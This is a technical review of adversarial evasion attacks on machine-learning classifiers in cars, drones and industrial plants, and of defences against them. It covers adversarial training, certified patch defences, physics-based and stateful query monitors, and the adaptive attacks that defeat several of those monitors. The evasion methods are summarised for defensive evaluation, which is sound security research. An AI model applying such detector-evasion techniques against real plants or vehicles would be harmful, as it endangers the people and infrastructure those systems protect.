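There are good reasons to expect that few attacks are detected and reported. When an intruder evades a plant's detector, it raises no alarm. A driver whose car shows the wrong speed limit may blame the car, and an investigator who finds stickers on a sign may take them for graffiti. Unless the car has stored the images, nobody can later check what its classifier did. Manufacturers may also prefer to fix a fault quietly. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate how detectable attacks are on a scale from 1 to 100, but the answers centred on 50 and varied too widely for the researchers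 to use.

Analysts mostly see attempts that did not fully work, as with the phishing pages. Incident records therefore overrepresent failed and clumsy attempts, which may partly explain why real attackers appear to use simple tactics.

The lack of recorded attacks is stronger evidence against attacks with conspicuous results than against subtle ones. A flooded plant or a series of crashes at the same junction would prompt an investigation, and a tank that overflowed while its recorded level stayed normal would point to false readings. It is therefore less likely that many evasion attacks have gone unnoticed after causing major physical damage than after causing small errors. But an investigator who is not looking for a manipulated classifier may still attribute the incident to a sensor fault or driver error.

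A systematic search would provide much better evidence than waiting for reports. Apruzzese and colleagues knew how many pages they had examined, so they could calculate a proportion. There is no such total for cars or plants, so the absence of attacks on them from the databases can't be turned into a proportion. If investigators randomly sampled 1,000 sign-reading errors from cars' stored images and found no deliberate alteration, they could conclude with about 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of such errors came from visible tampering. They would still miss any alteration that looked like ordinary dirt or wear.

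## Defences that harden the classifier or check its inputs

Engineers can defend a classifier without knowing how often it is attacked. They can change the model so that altered inputs are less likely to change its answer, or they can leave the model unchanged and check whether its inputs agree with other information, such as a physical law or a second sensor. Many defences of both kinds stop the attacks that existed when researchers designed them, but adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence, are much harder to stop.

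### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are on the training examples. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst permitted version of each example:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, L the loss, S the set of permitted perturbations, and E the average over the training examples. In each round, the training program searches for the δ in S that increases the loss most, then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on x + δ. The next search runs against the adjusted model. For a neural network, a ten-step search makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation.

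The choice of S determines which attacks the model learns to resist. Hoque and colleagues restricted S to false data that satisfy the power grid's equations and so pass the ordinary residual check. They added such data to the training set, including examples from an attacker's search that had already evaded the detector. Recall under attack rose from 0.26 to 0.53, while macro-F1 without an attack fell from 0.89 to 0.84. Adversarial training that did not enforce the grid's equations helped much less.

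The retrained detector still missed 47% of the false data. The true miss rate may be higher, because it is unclear from the test description whether the attacker ran a new search against the retrained detector.

A second experiment used recorded grid data and let the attacker edit the detector's inputs without obeying physical laws. Adversarial training raised macro-F1 from 0.67 to 0.82 against an attacker who queried the detector and changed physical measurements, and from 0.34 to 0.55 against one who could also change network-traffic features.

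A detector can have high overall accuracy and still miss many attacks. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) perturbed data from the attack days in SWaT, a water-plant dataset, to make 112,480 adversarial samples. They trained three types of classifier on these samples and 410,400 normal records, then tested them on the unperturbed data from the attack days. The best model was 95% accurate. But 88% of the test records were normal, so their random forest was 88% accurate without ever raising an alarm. The best model caught 63% of the attack records and raised no false alarms.

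The 63% is probably too high for new attacks, because the training samples were altered versions of the test data. The study suggests that perturbed samples can partly make up for a shortage of attack data, but it did not test whether an attacker could evade the retrained models.

Adversarial training for cameras has a similar weakness against new attacks. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that depth models trained on known attack patterns performed poorly on patterns not used in training. Researchers have extended adversarial training to protect object detectors against physical patches, as in *PBCAT* (2025), but Xie and colleagues knew of no version for the trackers that drones use to follow people.

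### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because a better search may find a perturbation that the training missed. Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee against small perturbations. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the answers.

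If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning category would get a share p of the votes, where p is more than half, no perturbation shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. The length is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The program has to estimate p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated high probability, and every answer requires many runs of the model.

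With σ = 0.1 and 90% of the votes, R is 0.128. Hoque and colleagues used noise of this size and let the attacker change each of 22 physical features by up to 0.1 standard deviations of that feature. Such a perturbation can be as long as 0.1 × √22, or 0.47, so the R from a 90% vote would cover only about a quarter of that length. R would cover the full length only if no more than about one vote in 700,000 went to another category.

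Hoque and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.80 for smoothing under the adaptive attack, which is an experimental result rather than a certified one. This is nearly as good as the 0.82 from adversarial training, but with smoothing, 9.1% of normal time windows set off an alarm. Each window lasts half a second, so operators would get a false alarm about every 5.5 seconds, which makes this version unusable in a control room.

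### Masking out a patch

A limit on Euclidean length suits small changes spread over many features. A sticker changes few pixels but can change them completely, so a defence against it needs a different kind of proof. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, covers parts of the image with blank squares called masks. The masks are large enough and close enough together that at least one completely covers the sticker, wherever it is.

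The defence first applies each mask to a separate copy of the image and classifies the copies. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes each copy that disagrees with the majority and tries a second mask in every possible position in turn. If a copy's answer stays the same wherever the second mask is placed, the defence returns that answer. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

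Suppose the model classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch. The first-round mask that covers the patch removes everything the attacker changed, so the model classifies that copy correctly under every second mask. If the model misclassifies a copy, its answer becomes correct when the second mask covers the patch. The second round therefore rejects any wrong minority answer and keeps any correct one, so the final answer is correct whether the first-round majority is right or wrong. The proof makes no assumption about the patch's content, so it also holds for adaptive attacks.

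However, few images meet the condition. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 images of German road signs, using 36 masks and assuming one square patch covering 2.4% of the image. With normal training, the defence certified only 1.7% of images for a small network and 4.8% for a larger one. A single mask over the centre can hide the digits that distinguish a 30 sign from an 80, and the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit images for the small network.

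The researchers then trained the networks on images covered by pairs of the same masks, so they learned to use whatever remained visible. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. With the defence, the larger network classified 93.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.2% for a normally trained one without it.

The defended network was 85.7% accurate on images with digitally added adversarial patches. However, each patch was designed against the undefended network and placed at one random location. Against the best possible patch, accuracy on these images must be between the certified 60.0% and 85.7%.

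Results are similar on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested PatchCleanser on it in *CertMask*. With PatchCleanser's best model, certified accuracy was 66.4% for a patch covering 1% of the image, 62.1% for 2% and 59.0% for 3%. Accuracy on clean images was about 84%.

Certifying an image with 36 masks takes 666 runs of the model, one for each mask and each pair of masks. Classifying an image takes between 36 and 666 runs. If each run took 5 milliseconds, 36 runs would take 0.18 seconds and 666 would take 3.3 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 46 metres in 3.3 seconds. Running several copies of the model at once would reduce the delay but require more powerful hardware.

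Lyu and colleagues propose CertMask, which needs less computation because the amount grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than its square. They report a certified accuracy of 75.5% for the 2% patch. When the masked copies disagree, CertMask looks for a category that appears exactly as often as the number of masks known to cover the patch. An attacker who can influence the remaining copies might make a second category appear equally often, so PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure.

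These percentages are for test images whose correct labels are known. A car's classifier has no such labels on the road, where an image may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual masking test can never certify an image on which a patch has succeeded. The test requires the classifier to give every masked copy the same label as the whole image, but the classifier now mislabels the whole image and correctly labels the copy in which the patch is covered.

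MRCert gets around this by using up to four masks at a time. On ImageNet with a patch 16 pixels wide, it certified the correct answer for 35.1% of patched images. A car could in principle act on certified answers and treat the rest with caution, but checking all 66,711 combinations of one to four masks from a set of 36 would be far too slow for driving.

### What a patch certificate leaves out

The certificate for road signs covers one square patch, 5 pixels wide in an image 32 pixels wide. If a stop sign 76 cm across fills the image, 5 pixels correspond to about 12 cm. The proof does not cover a 12 cm square sticker turned by 45 degrees, because containing it takes a square 17 cm wide. It also does not cover several separate stickers, or the poster that Eykholt and colleagues used to cover a whole sign. A designer can enlarge the masks or use more of them at once, but either change hides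 more of the sign and lowers certified accuracy.

Some physical changes are not confined to an area that a mask could cover. Altered lighting can affect the whole sign, and a scratched lens cover can affect the whole image. Even when they are not part of the attack, dirt, rain and motion blur replace the clean image with one that the defence might not have certified.

The proof also assumes that the sign has already been found in the image. If a patch makes the detector miss the sign or crop the image badly, the certified classifier never receives the input that the proof assumes, so certifying the label does not guarantee that the car will stop.

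### Checking readings against a grid's normal patterns

False data that obey the grid's equations pass the residual check, so Hoque and colleagues tested two further checks on the estimated state. The temporal check predicts each new estimate from earlier ones and adds up unexpected changes. It is weak against an attacker who introduces the error slowly, because the prediction adapts to the false trend.

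The other check uses the fact that the quantities in a grid's state normally vary together in a few patterns. On the 14-bus grid, six patterns were enough to describe the ordinary variation of 27 quantities. The check subtracts these patterns from each new estimate and measures the remainder. A false angle at one junction usually fits the patterns badly, no matter how slowly the attacker introduces it.

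The table shows the share of attacks that each check detected on two simulated grids. Each figure for an attack comes from 50 trials.

| False shift per time step | Temporal, 14 buses | Pattern, 14 buses | Temporal, 118 buses | Pattern, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |
| False alarms in runs without an attack | 4.5% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 1.1% |

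The pattern check was clearly better against slow attacks, but on the larger grid it missed about half of the slowest ones. It is known to be weak against an attacker who changes several junctions together so that the false state still fits the normal patterns. Hoque and colleagues calculated that, on average, 88% of a false shift in a single quantity falls outside the patterns on the smaller grid, which limits what such an attacker can change undetected. This is a geometric estimate, and a stronger test would use an attacker who searches for the best coordinated change.

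### Setting thresholds against the best attack

In 2018, Ghafouri and colleagues presented a detector that predicts each critical sensor's reading from other sensors. Designers usually set a detector's alarm thresholds by choosing an acceptable number of false alarms. Ghafouri and colleagues instead treat the choice as a game against an adaptive attacker. The defender sets the thresholds first, and the attacker, who knows them, responds with the most damaging attack that raises no alarm.

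The method starts with ordinary thresholds and calculates the best stealthy attack on each critical sensor. It lowers the threshold where that attack does the most damage and raises it where the attack does the least, so that total false alarms stay about the same. It then recalculates the attacks and repeats the process. For example, an attacker might be able to hide a 10% error in a tank level but only a 1% error in a temperature. Tightening the level detector might cause three more false alarms a day, which the defender could offset by loosening the temperature detector.

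In the simulated chemical plant, this method of choosing thresholds considerably reduced the damage from the best stealthy attack without increasing total false alarms. An undetected attack there can be serious, since one simulated attack on the sensors pushed the reactor's pressure above its safety limit within two hours. However, the researchers tested the method only with linear models, even though neural networks had tended to let larger errors through. The method also finds good thresholds rather than the best possible ones.

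More recent work has used the same kind of measure to test how useful a physical law is. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) studies 58 pedestrian counters in Melbourne, which cover only 1.18% of the city's walkable street segments. Its model estimates the flow on every street. People who walk into a junction must walk out again, apart from those who enter or leave buildings and stations, so the detector also raises its score when the estimated flows break this rule.

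The researchers gave a white-box attacker full knowledge of the model and the threshold, then calculated the most damage the attacker could do with and without the physical rule. With one compromised counter, the attacker could misplace 9.4% of the city's pedestrian-hours without the rule and 4.3% with it, a reduction of 54%. With 20 compromised counters, the attacker could invent a flow that nearly obeyed the rule, so the rule reduced the damage by only 19%, from 62.8%. The benefit mostly disappeared when the researchers replaced the street map with a network based on distance alone, which is good evidence that the physical rule produced it.

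The attacker's search may have missed worse attacks, so these reductions are only estimates. Errors in pedestrian counts also rarely endanger anyone. Water networks obey a similar conservation law and usually have many more sensors for their size, but the benefit there would have to be measured.

### Comparing a camera with earlier frames and other sensors

Camera images don't have to satisfy a conservation law, so defenders check for other kinds of consistency. A real person does not suddenly change shape, and two sensors pointed at the same obstacle should give matching distances. Xie and colleagues tested three such checks against the umbrella patterns that make a drone's tracker draw too small a box.

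PercepGuard examines how the tracking box moved over the last ten frames and raises an alarm if a second model classifies the object as something other than a pedestrian. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with a separate object detector's and also checks whether the person's posture changes naturally. The researchers tested both on recorded videos with four open-source trackers, then redesigned the patterns to make the false box appear consistent under each check. The table shows the average alarm rates.

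| Check | No umbrella | Original pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

VOGUES still flagged some of the redesigned patterns, but it also raised alarms 66.3% of the time for an ordinary umbrella. A threshold loose enough to avoid alarms on ordinary umbrellas would probably miss most of the redesigned patterns. The redesign made the attack less effective by at most about ten percentage points, and made it more effective against one tracker.

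The third check, VisionGuard, predicts a vehicle's motion from its earlier motion and raises an alarm when the actual motion differs from the prediction. In simulation, the original pattern evaded it at every threshold the researchers tried, including thresholds so strict that normal flight set off the alarm. The check works best when an attack makes a model's output jump from frame to frame, but a tracker is designed to follow its target smoothly, so a drone being drawn in also moves smoothly.

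These results have limits. Xie and colleagues had to rebuild part of VOGUES because its developers had not released it, tested VisionGuard against only one simulated attack, and did not test the redesigned patterns on the commercial drones. Even so, the fall from 60.7% to 2.8% is strong evidence that a check's high detection rate on existing attacks does not predict how well it will work against an attacker who knows about it.

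A second camera may not help either. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested a commercial stereo camera with a scratched glass cover over one side and the other side clean. The distance estimate was still wrong, because stereo vision needs both images to calculate a distance and the clean one could not serve as an independent check. Two defences left roughly 30% to 45% of the error in daylight and required considerable extra processing. One contrast-enhancement method made a night-time error worse, so that an object appeared 37.8% too close instead of 32.4%.

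Bhupathiraju and colleagues, who used repeating patterns to mislead stereo cameras, also found the best existing defences ineffective. They propose a check based on similarity scores, which measure how well a point in one image matches a point in the other. The check is sensible because a repeating pattern produces several almost equally good matches. However, an attacker who knows about it might design a pattern that produces less ambiguous scores, so the check also needs to be tested against adaptive attacks.

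Lidar measures distance directly and could provide a more independent reference, as *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* suggests. Its value depends on how the machine uses it, since Bhupathiraju's attack also affected a model that merges stereo images with lidar data. Merging produces a single estimate, which a false input can distort, whereas comparing separate estimates reveals when they disagree. The machine must then decide which estimate to use. If it brakes whenever they disagree, an attacker can stop it by corrupting either sensor, and if it brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, an attacker can hide a real one by corrupting either.

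### Authenticating sensor signals

The checks so far assume that false readings may reach the detector, whereas authentication tries to keep them out. The sensor and the receiver share a secret key, and the sensor uses it to calculate a short tag from each reading and a running message number. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. An intruder on the network who changes a reading cannot produce the right tag without the key. Resending an old message also fails because its number is out of date.

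Authentication would stop the attackers in most of the plant experiments, who change readings on their way to the detector, however much they know about the model. But it protects readings only between the device that adds the authentication tag and the device that checks it. An intruder who has taken over the controller that adds the tags can send false readings with valid tags. Authentication also doesn't help against an altered road sign, because the camera accurately records the altered sign.

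Authentication is hard to add to old equipment. Mustafa and colleagues note that industrial control devices have limited resources and that many are too outdated to support advanced protection. Some messages also have little room for an authentication tag. A message on a car's classic CAN network carries at most eight bytes of data, so a four-byte tag would take up half of it. Operators can put a separate device beside an old sensor to add the tags, but the short link between the two remains unprotected, and someone has to install the devices and manage their keys. Mustafa and colleagues consider passive monitoring of process data promising. It requires no changes to the old devices, but attackers may be able to evade the monitor too.

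Physical watermarking can authenticate a whole process without adding anything to the messages. The controller makes small, secret, random changes to its commands, for example by running a pump slightly faster or slower. Genuine flow readings follow these changes, but a recording from an earlier day does not, so the method is particularly useful against replay attacks. The plant has to tolerate the constant disturbances, and an intruder who can read the commands may be able to imitate the response. The method also requires something the controller can move. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues ruled it out for pedestrian counters because they only observe.

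### Why defences fail, and what a sound test requires

The checks that Xie and colleagues defeated are among many defences that researchers have broken. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and defeated seven, six of them completely. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and others defeated thirteen more, even though the designers of those defences had already tested them against adaptive attacks.

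Gradient masking is a common reason a defended model appears more robust than it is. Many attacks follow the model's gradient to find the most damaging change to an input. A defence may make the gradient useless without removing that change, so these attacks fail although the model is still vulnerable. Hoque and colleagues found signs of this in their grid detector, a random forest, which has no useful gradient. An attack designed on a neural-network surrogate reduced macro-F1 to 0.80, no better than the 0.79 from random search, but an attacker who queried the forest itself reduced it to 0.67. Testing with only the surrogate attack would have made the detector look fairly robust.

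Evaluators can check an attack by comparing it with random search or by removing the limit on the perturbation. An attacker who can change everything should always succeed, so an attack that still fails is faulty, and its failure under a stricter limit is little evidence that the defence works. The attacker must also search against the complete defended system, including any masks, thresholds and alarms, and search again whenever engineers retrain it. Only a certificate can prove that no attack exists, within its limits; a failed search cannot.

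False alarms can distort a comparison just as badly. A detector can catch more attacks by raising more alarms, so a fair test sets every detector to the same false-alarm rate and checks that rate on new data. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues found that a threshold set by one method to give a 1% rate gave 2.4% in practice, so they compared all the detectors at a measured rate of 1.1%. They also tried their detector on data from the pandemic, when habits in the city changed abruptly and nobody was attacking the counters, and its false-alarm rate was 42% in the first month. A test on normal weeks alone would have missed this, just as a test of VOGUES without an ordinary umbrella would have missed its false alarms.

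The choice of score matters too. The popular point-adjusted F1 counts an entire attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. On the pedestrian data, every detector scored between 0.91 and 0.96 against the white-box attacker, including detectors that typically raised no alarm within a week. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues reported this score only to show how misleading it is.

Detection delay is easier to interpret, but it needs to be compared with chance. The paper's own detector took a median of 64 hours to flag the white-box attack. At a false-alarm rate of 1.1% per hour, a detector that raised alarms independently at random would raise one within 63 hours half the time. The 64-hour delay is therefore weak evidence that the detector was responding to the attack. The reduction in the damage an attacker can do unnoticed is a better measure of the defence's effect.

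## Defences that limit what an attacker can learn

A sound test of a classifier's defences assumes that the attacker knows everything about them. Engineers can also try to limit what real attackers learn, for example by restricting the model's answers, encrypting the model file or changing the system before they finish studying it.

Security specialists distrust systems that depend on limiting what an attacker can learn. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this principle to machine learning, but allows a defender to keep a limited amount of information secret. A cipher's key is one such secret, because its owner can replace it after a leak.

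Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding how a well-built system works can make it harder to attack, since attackers must first work that out. They object to hiding as the main protection, because any flaw is still there to be found and outsiders who might have reported it cannot examine the system. A measure that hides information should therefore also be judged on how much protection remains once attackers have that information.

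### Fewer and less detailed answers

A cloud service can limit the number of queries and return labels without confidence values. Both steps slow model extraction and the search for adversarial inputs. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) note in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* that a defender can easily disrupt attacks that rely on confidence values by truncating the values or adding noise. Attacks that use only labels often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries.

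A car maker loses little by hiding confidence values, because the planning software can still use them inside the car, but customers of a cloud service may need them. Zhao and colleagues describe a general trade-off between protecting a model and providing a good service.

A query limit set to stop known attacks may not stop a new one that needs fewer queries. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers, cites an attack on an Android malware detector that succeeded 99% of the time with an average of 77 queries, whereas existing methods needed over 1,000. A limit also works only if the maker handles the queries, so it would not stop a car's owner from showing the camera as many signs as they like.

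### Monitoring series of queries

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for sequences that seem intended to produce an adversarial input. Monitors of this type compare each new query with earlier ones, because an attacker refining an input usually submits many near-copies of it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that a monitor called Blacklight reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. Researchers have proposed similar monitors against model extraction.

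Adaptive attacks soon defeated these monitors. Feng, Fawaz and Hooda (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, raised the attack success rate against recent monitors from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

Cameras create another difficulty because successive frames are nearly identical even when nobody is attacking. Lee and colleagues mixed attack queries with ordinary photographs and stills from camera feeds. On a model trained on ImageNet photographs, Blacklight's default settings caught 91% of the attack queries but also flagged 42% of the harmless images, mostly camera stills. After the researchers tuned Blacklight, it raised no false alarms but caught only 54% of the attack queries.

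Lee and colleagues added a second check, which looks for a trend in the model's confidence over a series of similar queries. An attacker who bases each query on earlier answers tends to produce such a trend. Their monitor caught all the attack queries and flagged 6% of the harmless images. They report that it also withstood the attack by Feng and colleagues.

The second check assumes that confidence shows no trend in harmless footage. This is plausible for a fixed camera, but a sign grows larger in the image as a car approaches, so a classifier's confidence may rise steadily. The monitor could flag an ordinary approach as an attack, so a car maker would have to test it on recorded drives first.

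Monitoring cannot detect an attacker's experiments on a surrogate model, and it detects queries to a privately owned car only if the car reports them to its maker.

### Encryption and protected hardware

Since a device must decrypt an encrypted model to run it, the model also needs protection while it runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that the device's other software cannot read, can provide that protection. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a design in which ordinary software passes the encrypted model to a program inside the TEE, which verifies the model's signature, decrypts it and runs it.

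TEEs have little memory, however. *Amulet* (2025) explains that most methods therefore split the model and load only portions at a time, and that phones and laptops have even less of this secure memory than servers. *MirageNet* (2026) leaves most of the model outside the TEE in disguised form and keeps the decryption keys inside. Its experiments assume that the TEE is perfectly secure, so they do not test how hard it is to break into one. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that many studies have found ways to bypass this kind of isolation. They also cite a survey that found that several strong protections require too much computation for microcontrollers, the small processors common in sensors.

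The same review contains good evidence that protecting the model file is worthwhile. In one study, researchers converted 92.6% of 244 model files from real apps into a form they could inspect fully. White-box attacks then succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for ordinary black-box attacks. But in another study, of ten real apps, attacks that used only the models' inputs and outputs succeeded 66.60% of the time, so keeping the file secret does not guarantee a success rate as low as 10%.

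Another study examined over 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Methods that read a device's memory or used side channels worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) stops an attacker from reading the model file, but the attacker can still query the model and use surrogates. Research has largely neglected this gap. About half of the defence papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed address theft of intellectual property. They classed none of the defence papers as a defence against adversarial attacks, although about a third of the attack papers are about such attacks. A defence that prevents a thief from making a commercially useful copy can still reveal enough for an attacker to build a good surrogate.

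### Different models on different devices

If every device runs a different model, extracting one should help an attacker less against the others. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, criticise defences that depend on the attacker not knowing how they work. In their design, the method can be public and only the resulting models are secret. When a car's computer is idle, it makes several randomly altered copies of the factory model and retrains them. The retrained models vote on each image, and strong disagreement signals a possible attack.

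The researchers used images of handwritten digits, everyday objects and German road signs. Inputs designed to fool the factory model fooled a new model 7% to 17% of the time. An attacker could still extract the new models by breaking into a particular car, but the car can replace them, much like a cipher's key. However, each car would rely on models that its manufacturer had checked only with an automatic accuracy test.

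Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, studied an attacker who extracts the model from one device and uses it to design inputs that fool other devices running the same app. Their defence, VeilNN, gives each user a different version of the model. It inserts groups of neurons whose effects cancel out, slightly changes the weights, and adds, splits and merges layers. Unlike Song and colleagues' method, it does not retrain the model.

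VeilNN was tested on standard image datasets with several types of network. The table shows the share of attacks that failed on the other devices as the permitted perturbation grew from the smallest to the largest tested.

| Defence | Attacks that failed on other devices |
|---|---|
| VeilNN | 56.92% → 35.29% |
| Retraining with different settings | 44.29% → 29.83% |
| Network with random layers | At most 5.19% |
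| Adversarial training, same model on every device | 0% |

Adversarial training did so badly because the attacker had an exact copy of the hardened model. VeilNN beat retraining by only 5 to 13 percentage points, far less than the abstract's reported improvement of over 33.16% on existing defences.

At the recommended settings, an average of 49.19% of attacks failed across five attack methods, so about half still carried over. In its conclusion, the paper describes this as a 49.19% reduction in the success rate, which is correct only if every attack succeeds between identical copies. The changes also reduced performance on ordinary images by about 3%.

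VeilNN offers little protection if the original model leaks. At one recommended setting, attacks succeeded 80.03% of the time when the attacker had the original, compared with 45.51% when the attacker had another user's version. The maker must protect the original particularly well.

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, 56% to 70% of attacks carried over to retrained models, compared with 7% to 17% in those by Song and colleagues. The two studies used different datasets and networks, but the choice of attack probably mattered too. Song and colleagues used an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools a particular model, and such a change may easily fail on another model. Their low figures may therefore not hold for an attacker willing to make larger changes. Neither study tested printed objects in front of a camera.

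### Networks that keep changing

An intruder in a plant's network has to learn which address belongs to which controller. A moving-target defence limits the time for this by changing the addresses regularly, but a badly timed change can delay a command to a valve or pump and disturb the process.

In *BALLAST*, Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026) use a model of the plant to predict the physical effect of each change before it takes place, and block any change that looks unsafe. They tested the system on an emulated network connected to a simulation of the SWaT water plant.

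In one test, an adversary used machine learning to predict the next arrangement of addresses. It succeeded 45.2% of the time when the changes followed a more predictable pattern. When BALLAST randomised the timing of the changes and limited the more predictable kind, the success rate was 8.3%. Guessing would succeed 3.1% of the time, so the adversary still learned something. In another test, 14.8% of an intruder's probes reached a live address, compared with 99.5% on a network that never changed.

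BALLAST's safety check kept the simulated plant within its safe limits in all 50 half-hour runs, while changing addresses at random pushed it outside them 18 times. A rival method that also used machine learning hid the addresses slightly better, with 12.4% of probes reaching a live one, but caused five violations. Fifty runs are too few to prove that BALLAST is safe. Its true violation rate could be as high as 5.8% per run, or nearly three violations a day in continuous operation.

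The BALLAST method can be public because its secret is a series of random choices that it renews every few minutes. It hides addresses, but not the classifier or the sensor readings. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that it does not stop an intruder who already knows a controller's real address. An intruder who can record traffic could probably still collect readings for a surrogate detector, but would find it harder to tell which device sent them.

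### Decoys and misleading data

Passive recording is hard to detect, so another approach is to let the eavesdropper record misleading data. Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues consider an attacker who records a controller's commands and the plant's responses, then trains a neural network to predict the plant's behaviour (*Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026). If that model is inaccurate, the attacker is less able to stay hidden later.

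The defender trains similar networks and uses them to find the small changes to the recorded responses that will most mislead the attacker's network. The researchers tested this on a simulated electric motor that repeatedly switched on and off. In the typical case, the largest error of the attacker's network was just over twice as large as with random noise of the same strength. With a different method of modelling the motor, it was about nine times as large.

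The neural-network comparison excludes eight networks with very large errors, all trained on data with random noise. Including them would have made the noise look more effective. The other modelling method needed no exclusions, so the advantage does not depend entirely on this choice.

The researchers intend the technique for decoys, such as a fake plant network set up to attract intruders. In a live plant, the altered measurements could affect the physical process. A decoy controls no real equipment, but its data must still look physically plausible, or an intruder with even a rough idea of the process may notice the deception.

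Fernandes and colleagues assumed that the attacker's networks had the same design as the defender's, and they acknowledged that the regular pattern of changes might be detectable. They measured prediction errors but did not test whether an attack based on the faulty model would be easier to catch. A decoy stops being useful once the intruder recognises it, and it does not affect recordings from the real plant.

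### When denying knowledge helps

None of these measures prevents an attacker from designing an attack on a public model and trying it on the target. Biggio and Roli describe how attacks developed on surrogate models defeated earlier defences that hid a model's gradient.

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested attacks built on public models. They assumed that secrecy, query limits and monitoring had stopped every other route, and that the attacker could neither train a model nor query the target repeatedly. They combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods, and the most successful combination reduced the accuracy of undefended models to 0% on three image datasets. However, these attacks changed image files digitally, and a real attacker might not know which combination would work. Existing patterns for hiding objects usually failed to transfer to commercial cars.

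PubDef, a defence by Sitawarin and colleagues, trains a model to resist attacks designed on a few public models. On ImageNet, it kept about 62% accuracy under the most successful attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model of the same design. On clean images, it was 78.6% accurate, compared with 80.4% for the undefended model and 63.0% for the adversarially trained one. If secrecy reliably blocks other kinds of attack, engineers can therefore train against those that remain and lose much less accuracy on clean images. This approach fails if the model leaks, because PubDef was not designed for an attacker who knows its parameters.

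Withholding information from attackers should help most when no public model resembles the target. A detector trained on one water plant's sensors has few public equivalents, so an intruder needs recordings from that plant. In a power grid, false data is much easier to detect when the attacker has incomplete knowledge of the grid's layout. Secrecy helps less for a road-sign classifier, because public models do the same job and anyone can buy a car that uses it. A car maker can still gain time by protecting the model file, if it can replace the model on every car after a leak.

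## When robustness is worth its cost, and what official rules ask

Most defences against evasion reduce accuracy, add computing time or cause more false alarms, even when nobody attacks. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that most organisations have no immediate reason to accept these drawbacks. They advise the typical company to keep its model as accurate as possible and to manage attacks through the design of the surrounding system.

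### The break-even accuracy

Their argument compares expected costs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error on an attack input costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that none fools the robust one, which still makes its usual share of mistakes on those inputs. The expected costs per input are then:

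Ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

Robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The robust model's gains and losses are equal when cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z. The left side is its gain on attacks, and the right side is its loss on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error are equally serious, this reduces to z = Ap, so the tolerable loss of accuracy equals the original model's accuracy times the share of inputs that are attacks. In the paper's example, a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks. The tolerable loss is 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building.

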